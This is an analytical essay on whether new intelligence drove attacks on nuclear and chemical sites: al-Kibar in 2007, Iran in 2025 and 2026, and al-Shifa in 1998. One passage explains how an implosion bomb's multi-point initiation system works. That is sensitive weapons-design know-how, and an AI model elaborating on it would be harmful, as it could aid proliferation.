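Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the reactor anyway. He had been asking for years why North Korean nuclear officials kept visiting Syria, and at the first White House meeting Hayden whispered to him that he had been right. Cheney argued that an attack would show Syria, North Korea and Iran what the United States would not tolerate. Bush's credibility was also at stake, because in October 2006 he had threatened North Korea with serious consequences if it spread nuclear technology.

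Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, accepted the evidence. She even remarked that she wished she had had such intelligence officers a few years earlier. But she feared that a strike would lead to war with both Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, and Israel's performance against Hezbollah in 2006 had shaken her faith in its military judgment. She was also deeply involved in talks with North Korea and in preparing a Middle East peace conference for later that year. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, joked that every administration gets one preemptive war against a Muslim country and that this one had already had its turn. (Strictly, Iraq was a preventive war.)

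Bush met his advisers on June 17 in the Yellow Oval Room of the White House residence, which kept the meeting off his public schedule. Two participants told the journalist Bob Woodward that Cheney was a "lone voice" for bombing and that Bush rolled his eyes after Cheney spoke. Cheney had more support in the wider administration. Abrams and colleagues write that some of them also favored an American attack, while others preferred to leave the attack to Israel or were sympathetic to diplomacy.

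It is unclear when Bush decided. Hayden remembers him ending the discussion by saying that this was not an imminent danger, so the United States would not attack. But one of Makovsky's sources says that Bush had come to listen, not to decide. Two days later, Olmert saw Bush in Washington and asked him to bomb the reactor. Olmert then went home and told a few ministers that he understood the Americans would do it. Bush chose a different plan on July 12.

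The plan was a public ultimatum. An American envoy would tell Assad to start dismantling the reactor, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would oversee the work. In Hayden's version, the White House would also publish the photographs, give Syria a few days or weeks, and bomb the reactor if Assad refused. The one weakness Hayden saw was that Assad would have time to take hostages among the roughly 7,000 Americans in Syria.

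Olmert had other objections when Bush telephoned him the next morning. He thought Assad would agree to talk and then stall until the reactor was running. The Israelis also expected publicity to ruin the surprise they would need for a raid of their own. The photographs were Israel's, so Washington wanted Israeli consent before publishing them, but Dagan refused. Bush offered to send Rice to the region, but Olmert was not interested.

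The ultimatum had another problem. If Bush could not justify bombing in July because his agencies had low confidence that the reactor was meant for weapons, they would probably have been no more confident a few weeks later, when he would have had to carry out the threat. An outright refusal from Assad might have given Bush the justification he lacked, but Assad was more likely to comply slowly and partially, which would have left Bush in no better position to order an attack.

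Bush did not try to stop Israel, and he promised Olmert that the Americans would keep quiet. American officials later said that Israel had neither asked for nor received a green light, and that the United States had shared intelligence but had not helped with targeting. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Bush had not given Olmert a red light either, and that Olmert "saw it as green."

### Did low confidence decide the matter?

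In his memoir, Bush says he told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program." If that was his reason, the agencies' low confidence was decisive, which is easy to believe because Bush had gone to war in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. He would have had to tell Congress that the evidence came from Israel, and members would surely have asked how confident the CIA was. Makovsky writes that Bush felt he no longer had the political cover for a strike once he heard the words "low confidence".

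Abrams and colleagues say that Bush's advisers had few doubts about the reactor's purpose and that the real dispute was over what to do about it. Zenko concludes that Bush worried mainly about the risks to American interests of another attack on a Muslim country. Most of Rice's and Gates's arguments would have been just as strong if somebody had found a reprocessing plant in June. Eliot Cohen, one of the three former officials, told Makovsky that many in the administration were deeply reluctant to start what they thought would be a third Middle Eastern war.

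The grade may not have been neutral. According to Woodward, whom Lewis quotes, Hayden told others he had deliberately presented the findings in a way that would discourage a strike, because the intelligence was weak. Hayden denied this in print, saying "That's not what intelligence does", and thought a souvenir coin might have caused the misunderstanding. The CIA staff who worked on the reactor case had made the coin after the bombing and put their slogan on it, "No core, no war." Hayden said the slogan meant that the reactor had to go, but without a general war in the region, and that it did not rule out bombing.

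Even by Hayden's account, the people assessing the evidence shared a policy aim. That is uncomfortable, but it does not show that they distorted their assessment. They had not found a reprocessing plant, and after the intelligence failure on Iraq they could hardly have omitted that.

The low grade probably made it easier for Bush to refuse but was not his main reason. A high grade would have removed his stated reason and strengthened Cheney's case, but Bush would still have had two wars to fight, secretaries of state and defense who did not want a third, and a CIA forecast that bombing would start one. If Hayden describes Bush's ultimatum correctly, it also suggests that the grade was not the main reason, because threatening force would have been unwise if Bush believed he had no grounds to use it.

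The missing parts of the program did matter to Bush, because they showed that Syria was still well short of a bomb. This is presumably what he meant by saying that the danger was not imminent. The same evidence could not reassure Olmert, who was worried about an earlier date, when the reactor would start and become too dangerous to bomb.

### The war that analysts expected

The CIA's analysts forecast war because they thought Assad was too weak to survive another humiliation and would have to retaliate. International pressure had forced him to withdraw his troops from Lebanon in 2005, after the murder of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafic Hariri. Dagan, like the Israeli military's psychologists, expected Assad to do nothing if Israel attacked covertly and kept quiet. He pointed out that Assad had always avoided fighting Israel directly and had hidden the reactor even from his Russian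 allies.

Assad did not retaliate. Hayden has since admitted that Dagan was right and "my analysts were wrong."

This criticism of the analysts may be a little harsh. They were asked what would happen if American bombers openly destroyed the reactor, and nobody ever tried that. Dagan was predicting the response to a raid that Assad could pretend had not happened. According to American diplomatic cables, Syria put its mobile missiles on high alert after the Israeli strike, so retaliation was at least possible. The analysts' clearest mistake was to assume that any attack would publicly humiliate Assad. Washington helped Dagan's prediction come true by keeping silent after the strike. Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project at once, but Rice persuaded Bush to wait. The CIA did not conclude that the danger of war had passed until April 2008.

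### What inspectors found

After the bombing, Syrian crews cleared the ruins at night and under tarpaulins. They demolished the remains of the building on October 10, 2007, buried the debris and put up a new building on top. They also began a pipeline from the site's pumps to a water-treatment plant, which would have given the pumps an innocent purpose. The White House said in April 2008 that the cover-up had strengthened its belief that the reactor was not peaceful. The cover-up was weaker evidence than the White House suggested, because Syria had broken its agreement with the IAEA by not declaring the reactor and so had reason to hide it whatever it was for. The intelligence officials who briefed reporters that day still had low confidence that the reactor was meant for weapons.

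Washington gave the IAEA its evidence only that same day. Crail reports that the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticized the delay and said that Israel had undermined verification by bombing first. Syria allowed one inspection, in June 2008. The agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* lists the grounds, including the building's dimensions, the pumping equipment, the uranium particles in the samples and the inconsistencies in Syria's explanation. In June 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred it to the Security Council.

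For years afterwards, Syria kept inspectors away from three other sites that they suspected were linked to the reactor. Inspectors took samples there in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained processed uranium. An IAEA spokesman told the Associated Press that the particles came from one of the three sites and that some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The particles suggest that Syria had been working on its own uranium supply as well as a reactor.

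Much stronger evidence came from the government that replaced Assad's. In July 2026, it told the IAEA that it had discovered a cache of nuclear material, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) says the agency also confirmed that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. At al-Kibar, excavators uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. In September the IAEA's board ended its finding against Syria, by consensus according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026).

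American analysts had therefore missed a fuel plant in 2007, as Lewis had suspected. They may have been right that there was no working reprocessing plant. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) says the agency linked one of the related sites to "planned reprocessing activities". But Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) points out that the agency does not say Syria ever operated such a plant or separated any plutonium. If Hayden had known about the fuel rods and the reprocessing plans in June 2007, he could hardly have kept his confidence low.

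There is still no public evidence that Syria worked on a warhead. In August 2026, *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* (Stricker and Sharawi, 2026) listed possible North Korean help with weaponization among the open questions. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, had earlier told the Associated Press that some of Syria's activities were, in the agency's judgment, "probably related to nuclear weapons". He was more careful in September 2026, when he called the reactor very efficient at making material for weapons but added that "intentions cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

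## Did new evidence of weapons work cause the 2025 attack on Iran?

Israel began bombing Iran early on June 13, 2025, and said it had new intelligence about Iranian work on a bomb. Most of Iran's nuclear program, unlike Syria's, was already known. Inspectors visited its enrichment plants, and the IAEA regularly published the size of its uranium stock. A discovery could change assessments of the program only if it concerned weaponization or something Iran had hidden from the inspectors. American and Israeli agencies had been finding signs of weapons research for about two years before the war, and Israel made further claims in the weeks before and after the war began. Whether any of this caused the attack depends largely on when Israel decided to strike.

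### The explosives building at Parchin

Iran ran a nuclear weapons program called the Amad Plan until 2003, when its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, suspended it. According to Ynet's *Operation Narnia*, which summarizes an investigation by The Washington Post and the television program Frontline, the CIA had signs as early as 2023 that some scientists were looking for ways to build a weapon faster if Khamenei changed his mind. The scientists belonged to SPND, a covert unit of the defense ministry. The CIA thought Iran could assemble a crude device in about six months from the uranium it already had, though no ballistic missile could deliver it.

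More evidence arrived in 2024, when American and Israeli agencies detected computer modeling, metallurgy and explosives research at Parchin, a military complex about 20 miles southeast of Tehran. Ravid (2024) first reported this for Axios in *Israel Destroyed Active Nuclear Weapons Research Facility in Iran, Officials Say*, and Naharnet's *Israel destroyed Iranian nuclear arms research facility in October attack* relays the story in detail. The scientists could present all of the research as civilian work, and an American official said that most of the Iranian government didn't know about it.

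In June 2024 White House officials privately warned Iran about the research, hoping the scientists would stop, but the work continued. The United States also revised its official assessment that summer. For several years the Director of National Intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. The 2024 report left that sentence out and said that Iran's activities "better position it to produce a nuclear device, if it chooses to do so." The research is the best-attested discovery in the Iranian case, because an intelligence service other than Israel's shared it and changed a published judgment.

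Some of the research took place in a building called Taleghan 2. Amad scientists had tested explosives there in the early 2000s, using a blast chamber and a flash x-ray machine that could photograph the inside of an explosion. Iran began cleaning up the site in 2011, after the IAEA asked to visit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024) reviews commercial satellite images from the following years, which show only a white vehicle sometimes parked outside and equipment stacked along a wall. Nobody could have inferred weapons research from those images, so the agencies must have had other sources. A Western government confirmed to the institute that weapons research had recently taken place in the building. The institute thought the building probably held equipment for making very pure plastic explosives, but could not establish what the scientists had done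 with it.

On October 1, 2024, Iran fired a large salvo of missiles at Israel. As Israel prepared to retaliate, President Joe Biden asked Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu not to attack Iran's nuclear facilities. Taleghan 2 offered a way around the request because Iran had never declared the building and, like Assad in 2007, could not complain without admitting that it had broken its treaty obligations. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of October 25, along with three others at Parchin where Iran mixed missile propellant. An Israeli government source told the institute that one purpose was to send a message.

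Israel would have retaliated for the missiles that month even if it had not known about Taleghan 2, and the discovery only added one building to its target list.

Iran covered the ruins within ten days and put up screens to block the view from the ground. This is consistent with an effort to remove sensitive equipment, though an army might also screen off an ordinary bombed workshop. When a reporter asked about the site, Grossi said the IAEA had no information that nuclear material had ever been there. The institute pointed out that nobody had claimed it had been. Scientists can do a lot of work on the explosive parts of a bomb without any uranium in the building.

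### What Israel claimed in 2025

On the first day of the war, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) set out its public case in *Information on the Iranian Nuclear Project* (2025). It said that Iran was approaching a "point of no return" and had a secret plan to develop every part of a weapon. The attached documents came from an Iranian archive that Israel had exposed in 2018, so they could show what the Amad scientists had done two decades earlier but not what anyone was doing in 2025.

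The more specific claims came out through leaks. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* describes the material Israel gave its allies, as relayed by one authoritative source. *Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence*, by Ward, Seligman and Volz (2025) in The Wall Street Journal, reports what American officials remembered of the Israeli briefings. *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, a Washington Post investigation by Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, covers the same briefings and the Israeli deliberations.

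| Israeli claim | Who reported it | Was it new? | Support from outside Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret "Special Progress Group" was preparing a faster route to a bomb | The Economist; the Israeli government published part of the story | Yes, if true | Partial: American agencies agreed that scientists were looking for shortcuts |
| The scientists had hidden nuclear material from the IAEA | The Economist | Yes | None in public |
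| Scientists were working on multi-point initiation | Ward and colleagues; Shih and colleagues | Partly: Iran had done such work before 2003 | American officials accepted that research was going on, but not that it meant a decision to build |
| They were also working on neutrons and plastic explosives | Ward and colleagues; Shih and colleagues | Partly, for the same reason | The same |
| The scientists were about to meet Iran's missile commanders | The Economist | Yes | None in public |

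Israel dated the Special Progress Group to about 2019 and named its founder as Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the Amad Plan, whom Israel assassinated in November 2020. The group's task was to shorten the time Iran would need to build a bomb once Khamenei ordered one. It supposedly stepped up its research at the end of 2024, after Israel had wrecked Iran's air defenses and its main allies. An Israeli Army Radio correspondent, cited by the Institute for the Study of War (2025), reported that Iran formed a "weapons group" in the months after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and that the group was already conducting successful experiments on components. The two reports may describe different teams. If they describe the same one, a founding date after October 2023 would mean that Iran had recently changed course, whereas a 2019 date would mean that Israel had been late to discover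 an old arrangement.

Multi-point initiation is the most technical of the claims. In an implosion bomb, a layer of high explosive surrounds the fissile core and squeezes it until a chain reaction can start. The squeeze must be almost perfectly even. A charge set off at one spot would push harder on one side, so it must be set off at many points over its whole surface at the same instant. Iran's method, which its scientists called a shock wave generator, used two hemispherical shells with plastic explosive packed into channels on the outside. One detonator on each hemisphere started a detonation that travelled along the channels and reached all the points on the main charge together. The plastic explosive had to be extremely pure because timing errors of nanoseconds could spoil the effect. Iran reportedly tested a small version at Taleghan 2 in 2003.

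According to Ward and colleagues, the Israelis described the neutron research and also work on fitting fissile material into an explosive device. The American officials replied that all this showed only that Iran was still doing research, some of it on subjects it had already studied before 2003.

Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu on Iran who supported the war, conceded to Shih and colleagues that there was never a "smoking gun" showing that the scientists had broken new ground on forbidden work such as a multi-point detonation device. They worked in academic settings and seemed to be hiding research that was hard to explain as purely civilian. According to a more alarming Israeli television report, the scientists were working on components they had never touched before. The discrepancy is hard to resolve without knowing which components those were.

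The hidden material and the planned meeting would have been the most important items if they were true. David Albright, a physicist who has spent decades studying secret nuclear programs, told The Economist that Western agencies generally accepted most of the dossier but that these two claims were new to him. The importance of the hidden material depends on how far Iran had enriched it, which the dossier did not specify. A secret stock of highly enriched uranium would have given Iran a route to a bomb that inspectors could not watch, while natural uranium would have been much less useful. The IAEA reported that month that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, but those findings came from an old investigation and do not confirm that the Special Progress Group had its own stock.

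The Israelis saw the planned meeting as a sign that Iran was about to start fitting a warhead to a missile, since the missile commanders would be learning the secret for the first time. That interpretation is plausible, but the meeting had not yet taken place. Even if the Israelis were right, Iran might still have needed a long time to make a warhead small enough for a missile and attach it.

### Whether a missing order mattered

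In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorized the program he suspended in 2003. American agencies reviewed this judgment during the spring and still held it when Israel attacked. A person briefed by Israeli officials told Shih and colleagues that the Israelis also assessed that Khamenei had given no order.

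Grossi said on June 17 that the IAEA "did not have proof of a systemic effort" to move toward a weapon, according to *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025). This was weaker than a finding that no such effort existed. The IAEA deals mainly with nuclear material, and weapons work such as computer modeling and explosives testing may involve none.

John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, thought it mattered little whether Khamenei had ordered a bomb. At a closed Senate hearing, he said that believing Iran did not intend to build one was like believing that a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field did not intend to score. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, had made a similar argument to the Senate a week earlier. He said that Khamenei had not made the final decision, but that if he did, Iran could have enough weapons-grade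 uranium for up to ten bombs in three weeks.

Ratcliffe's comparison of Iran to a football team on the one-yard line assumes that a government close to having a bomb must want to build one. A government might prefer to stop short, because being able to build a bomb frightens its enemies without giving them as good a reason to attack as building one would. American intelligence had judged since 2007 that Iran was technically capable of building a weapon, and Khamenei had not ordered one in the 18 years since. The comparison works better as a point about warning time. If Iran needed two years to build a bomb after an order, its rivals would have plenty of time to notice and respond, but if it needed only a few weeks, they could infer very little about the following month from the absence of an order.

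Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon varied widely. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Washington research center CSIS, reports that American analysts estimated Iran would need one or two weeks to produce the material and at least three months to make a deliverable weapon. The Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. These estimates differ partly because they describe different weapons. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* quotes Netanyahu as saying on the first day of the war that Iran could have a weapon within "a year" or "a few months".

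Ariel Levite, a former Israeli security official, called the dispute hairsplitting. Outsiders had seen Iran shorten the time it needed to build a weapon, he said, and could interpret this either as a decision to build one or as preparation in case it later decided to. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, thought that American and Israeli analysts agreed more with each other than with their own leaders. This seems true of Washington, where President Donald Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony by saying "I don't care what she said".

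### The uranium that everybody could see

Ratcliffe's argument relied on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA measured and reported, and did not need the Israeli dossier. Enriching that uranium to weapons grade would take little further work. The stock grew from about 275 kilograms in February 2025 to about 409 kilograms in May, according to Just Security. The IAEA estimated that it had reached 440.9 kilograms by June 13 (Eichner 2026, *Netanyahu ignores war’s toll, but what did intelligence say*). With further enrichment, this would have been enough for about ten bombs.

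The growth of Iran's uranium stockpile did change what Iran could do, and governments could learn of it without spies. But it does not explain well why the attack came in June. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in May that Iran could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a week. Because that time was already so short, more uranium mainly increased the number of bombs Iran could make and hardly brought the first one closer. There was no deadline comparable to the date when the Syrian reactor would start operating.

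The Israeli statement of June 13 mentioned both the uranium and the secret weapons plan, and many later speeches conflated the two. Measurements of the uranium were excellent evidence of enrichment, but they could not confirm that anyone had hidden nuclear material or arranged a meeting with missile commanders.

### When Israel decided

By most accounts, preparations for the attack began in the autumn of 2024. In September Israel killed much of the leadership of Hezbollah, whose rockets had been Iran's best means of retaliating against an Israeli attack. In October Israel destroyed much of Iran's air defense system. According to Shih and colleagues, Netanyahu then gave a general order to prepare for a strike, and intelligence officers began listing scientists and commanders to kill.

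In *An untold story of the Iran war*, an article for the newspaper Israel Hayom, Ilnai reports from Israeli planners that the operation began to take its final form only in October 2024. Officials told him that the collapse of Hezbollah, the October air strikes and Trump's election in November made an attack seem possible. By December, he writes, Israel's leaders no longer debated whether to attack, only when. He describes weapons research as a set of targets but does not list it among the reasons for the change.

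The Washington Post dates the firm decision a little later. Two people told its reporters that by March 2025 senior Israeli officials had decided to strike by June at the latest, with or without the Americans. One of them said the reason was that Iran would have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year. Netanyahu then had to wait because Trump told him in April that the United States would negotiate with Iran first. In a television interview during the war, Netanyahu said he had made the decision "several months ago" and fixed the exact date only two weeks before the attack.

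The order of events counts against the view that the 2025 claims triggered the war. Israel National News, citing the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12, reports that political leaders told the military to prepare an attack in November 2024, and that military intelligence set up a special team on Iran's nuclear work immediately afterwards. The team warned of a systematic weapons project in January 2025. In May, the head of military intelligence, Shlomi Binder, also warned that Iran was getting closer to a bomb. The warnings may have been sound, but the government had asked its officers to plan an attack before it received them. A team created then was likely to find reasons for concern, if only because more people were looking.

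American agencies also noticed the preparations. Late in 2024 they warned Washington that Israel would probably attack in the first half of 2025. The warning came about six months before the war, and well before the Israelis briefed them on the claims that supposedly made it urgent. The warning is better evidence about timing than anything Israeli leaders said afterwards, although the public knows of it only through anonymous officials.

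Several factors seem to have narrowed the choice of date within June. Israel had smuggled drones and missile launchers into Iran, and each extra week increased the chance that they would be found. Kurilla, who had helped Israel plan, was about to retire. Trump had given Iran 60 days to accept a deal, and Ynet reports that the deadline expired on June 12, a few hours before the attack. Israeli military intelligence was calculating every day how many senior Iranians it could kill at once. None of these accounts mentions the planned meeting with the missile commanders as a reason for the date.

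The 2024 evidence is harder to dismiss. American and Israeli officials were discussing the modeling and explosives research in the same autumn that Netanyahu gave his order, so it came early enough to have influenced him. But he had warned about an Iranian bomb for decades and had not attacked before. In the autumn of 2024 he had new intelligence and a much weaker enemy, and nobody outside his circle can say how much each contributed to his decision. Israel might well have attacked at the same time without knowing about the research, given what Hezbollah and Iran's air defenses had just lost. It is hard to imagine a June attack on the same evidence if Hezbollah and the air defenses had been intact.

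The later claims may also have helped build support for an attack. Netanyahu could postpone his decision in April, so he could presumably still have cancelled it, and he needed his generals and spy chiefs to support an attack in the middle of American negotiations. The Economist writes that the evidence "galvanised" the security establishment into backing one. It adds that the same establishment had clashed with Netanyahu and earlier prime ministers over Iran, so its support was not automatic. Some officials might have asked for more time without Binder's warning in May, but no account names anyone who changed sides because of it.

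The intelligence about the scientists shaped the attack itself much more clearly. Netanyahu said he gave instructions to go after them. Officers listed the 100 most important scientists and narrowed the list to about a dozen. Israel killed 11 senior scientists during the 12 days of war, many of them at home. The Washington Post and the research group Bellingcat verified that five of these strikes harmed 71 civilians, and that one of the five, on an apartment building in Tehran, killed ten, including a two-month-old baby.

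Nothing that Israel learned in 2025 turned its policy around as the photographs of al-Kibar had in 2007.

### The fear of not noticing

Israeli officials deny that they attacked because they had the opportunity. One agreed that there had never been a better time, but told Shih and colleagues that this would not have been enough. "The reason we operated is necessity," the official said, and asked what would happen if Iran broke out and Israel could not detect it.

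According to Ynet's summary of the Frontline investigation, by the spring of 2025 Israeli analysts were no longer confident they would find out in time if Khamenei secretly ordered a bomb. Hamas had surprised them completely in October 2023, and CSIS suggests this failure made them more worried about Iran. Albright also thought the Israelis feared for "their own ability to detect and act in time".

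The argument compares the time Iran would need to build a bomb after an order with the time Israel would need to learn of the order and stop it. Once the first is shorter than the second, any proof would arrive too late to act on. The Israelis seem to have meant this by a "point of no return", which concerned their own ability to stop Iran at least as much as Iran's progress.

This gives the discoveries of 2024 a role that the dates alone do not show. Research on shortcuts was alarming because it shortened the first interval, even if every scientist involved was only preparing for an order that might never come. An Israeli leader could accept the American judgment that no order had been given and still conclude that Israel should attack, a case that Debs and Monteiro's model allows.

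The fear is much less useful for explaining the date of the attack. Analysts who lose confidence in their warning system in the spring have a reason to attack in April, June or October. Iran's plan to restore its air defenses explains why October looked too late. The fear is also hard to test, because a quiet month could mean that Iran was doing nothing or that Israel had missed its work. No ordinary intelligence report could have reassured anybody who held the fear strongly.

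Israel also had very good intelligence on Iran. The Mossad had agents inside the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and its officers knew where the scientists slept. Israel could still have missed an order given to a handful of trusted people, so the worry was reasonable. But it might have expected to notice if the scientists all suddenly began to work on something else.

The attack made Iran's nuclear program harder to monitor. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer account for the highly enriched uranium. Danny Citrinowicz, who once led the Iran analysts in Israeli military intelligence, complained within days that Israel no longer knew where the uranium or the centrifuges were. He thought an agreement would have left fewer unknowns. If the motive was fear of missing a secret rush to build a bomb, the gain from killing scientists and destroying centrifuges has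 to be weighed against this loss of oversight.

### The war of February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier and planned technical talks for the following week. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program.

The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) found no evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment or was trying to dig up its 60 percent uranium, most of which was probably in tunnels at Esfahan. Neither Trump nor Netanyahu presented evidence of weaponization when they went to war. Iran had continued building at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that might become dangerous once it was operating. Iran would have needed longer to build a bomb in February 2026 than in June 2025, and Grossi said it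 had not been days or weeks away from one.

The association opposed the war and called it illegal, so a second source may be useful. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) quotes Gabbard, Trump's own intelligence chief, who said in written testimony in March that there had been "no efforts" to rebuild enrichment since the 2025 strikes. She omitted that statement when she spoke to senators, and explained that she had run short of time.

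Other American officials gave reasons largely unrelated to a nuclear discovery. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States knew Israel would attack and expected Iran to retaliate against American forces. An unnamed official told reporters that the short-term threat came from conventional missiles. On March 2, Grossi noted that no nuclear facility had yet been hit.

The Israeli military announced a nuclear discovery on the fourth day of the war. In The Times of Israel's *IDF says it destroyed secret underground site where Iran moved nuclear project*, a spokesman says that scientists had been secretly developing weapons capabilities at Minzadehei, an underground site on the edge of Tehran. AFP's *Israel army says struck 'covert underground' nuclear site in Iran* (2026) adds that the military displayed a map and spoke of a "key component" for nuclear weapons. Israeli intelligence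 had found the site by following scientists who tried to travel there unnoticed, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). That surveillance must have started before Israel bombed the site on March 3, and perhaps before the war, so the discovery could have influenced Israel's decision to go to war. If it did, it is odd that neither government mentioned it on February 28, when it would have been their best argument.

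Later reporting suggests a different aim, which was to overthrow the Iranian regime. IsraelInfo's *"Leaks" about the War*, a Russian-language digest of the coverage, reports that shortly before the war Trump asked his security chiefs whether a massive strike would bring down the regime, and that Gabbard presented a skeptical assessment. *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran* (Eyal, 2026) describes an Israeli plan to create the conditions for the regime's fall through a Kurdish invasion and mass protests, with the former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as an alternative leader. The United States halted the central part of the plan. A government that wants to overthrow another does not need evidence of a bomb to attack, although it would probably welcome such evidence.

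### What has come out since

Netanyahu's claims about how close Iran was to a bomb have grown stronger since the wars. On the first day of the 2025 war, he said an Iranian bomb was months or a year away. In June 2026, after the United States and Iran announced an agreement to end the second war, he said Iran would already have had atomic bombs if Israel had not acted. He told a campaign audience in September 2026 that Iran had been "about to make atomic bombs". Eichner compared these claims with the public intelligence from before the wars and found evidence of a serious danger but none of a bomb under construction. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman went further in a Hebrew article, *Netanyahu Inflates a Danger to Giant Proportions* (2026), in which a senior official accuses the prime minister of lying.

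Bergman and Robovitz (2026), in another Hebrew article, report that on the morning after the 2025 war ended, Netanyahu's office pressed Israeli officials to certify Trump's claim that Iran's nuclear sites were totally destroyed. A leaked Pentagon report had contradicted the claim. One senior intelligence official refused, shouting at a superior that the data to judge the damage did not yet exist, but Israel's Atomic Energy Commission issued a statement that the strikes had set Iran back by many years. This episode concerns the damage, not the evidence from before the war, and it would be unfair to assume that officers invented the earlier warnings under the same pressure. The person Israeli officials briefed in 2025 did not think their agencies had shaded the intelligence, but accused Netanyahu of "taking the inch and running a mile with it".

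The hidden nuclear material and the meeting with the missile commanders have still not been publicly confirmed. The Frontline investigation supports the milder Israeli claim that scientists were studying how to build a crude device quickly. It also found that neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed Iran had begun turning its nuclear material into a weapon.

The first attack of the 2026 war killed Khamenei, who had refused for more than two decades to order a nuclear weapon. That refusal had been central to the American judgment. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays a New York Times report from July that his son and successor, Mojtaba, is far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father was. American intelligence believes he wants a warhead that could eventually fit on a long-range missile. Officials added that much of their evidence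 about his views dated from before the war, and that he had not appeared in public since an Israeli strike wounded him.

That same month, American news organizations reported that Israel had told Washington that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges and some enriched uranium into Pickaxe Mountain. This discovery was also disputed. Senior American and Israeli defense sources had been telling The Jerusalem Post (2026) that the site posed no current threat. The newspaper later concluded that Netanyahu had hoped to persuade Trump to strike, and that some Israeli defense officials went along because they wanted the site eliminated before it opened. It could not establish whether Israelis had exaggerated the intelligence or Americans had exaggerated what Israel told them. Trump had already promised in a radio interview to "take out" the mountain, though he also said he saw no activity there.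 By early September, neither country had ordered an attack on it.

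## What have governments done with other discoveries, right and wrong?

At al-Kibar the evidence was correct, and an attack followed within six months. Sorting other discoveries by whether the evidence was correct and whether anyone used force helps show how typical that sequence is.

| | Force followed | No attack followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence largely right** | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Natanz, 2002; Fordow, 2009; Iran's halt in warhead work, 2007 |
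| **Evidence wrong or never confirmed** | Al-Shifa, 1998; Iraq, 2003 | Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 |

The right-hand column covers only the years just after each discovery, so it leaves out the bombing of Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. Taleghan 2 could be listed with al-Kibar in the table, although the Taleghan 2 discovery only added a building to the targets of a raid Israel was already planning.

### The soil sample from Khartoum

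On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. President Bill Clinton said the factory was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and was making an essential ingredient of nerve gas. Few attacks have depended so heavily on one piece of physical evidence, although the attack on al-Shifa was not purely a counterproliferation strike, because Clinton was trying to keep a chemical weapon from a terrorist group.

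The evidence was soil that a CIA operative had collected just outside the factory. Rouhi's *Analytical credibility* (C&E News, 1999) reports that the operative supposedly took it about two months before the strike and that a laboratory analyzed it a month later. According to the CIA, the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical that forms near the end of one process for making the nerve agent VX.

Linking the soil to bin Laden took several more steps. The CIA concluded that nobody used EMPTA commercially, so its presence pointed to work on VX. The agencies also believed that the factory belonged to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, which oversaw the country's chemical weapons work. Bin Laden had given the corporation money while he lived in Sudan, so he might be able to get nerve gas from it.

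Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who served on the National Security Council staff in 1998, defended this reasoning three years later in The New York Review of Books. They quote a senior intelligence official who told reporters just after the strike that the agencies knew "with high confidence" that al-Shifa produced the precursor. The soil sample did not justify that confidence, because a chemical in the ground outside a factory might also have come from something stored there briefly or spilled from a truck. Benjamin and Simon concede that senior officials went further by speaking of chemical weapons production when they had evidence only of EMPTA. They also quote Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who wrote that the intelligence did not show what role, if any, the factory had in a VX program.

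Pillar also offered some support for the sample. The CIA had sampled other suspicious sites in Sudan, and only the al-Shifa sample contained the precursor EMPTA. If the laboratory had been prone to finding EMPTA in any Sudanese soil, the other samples should have tested positive too.

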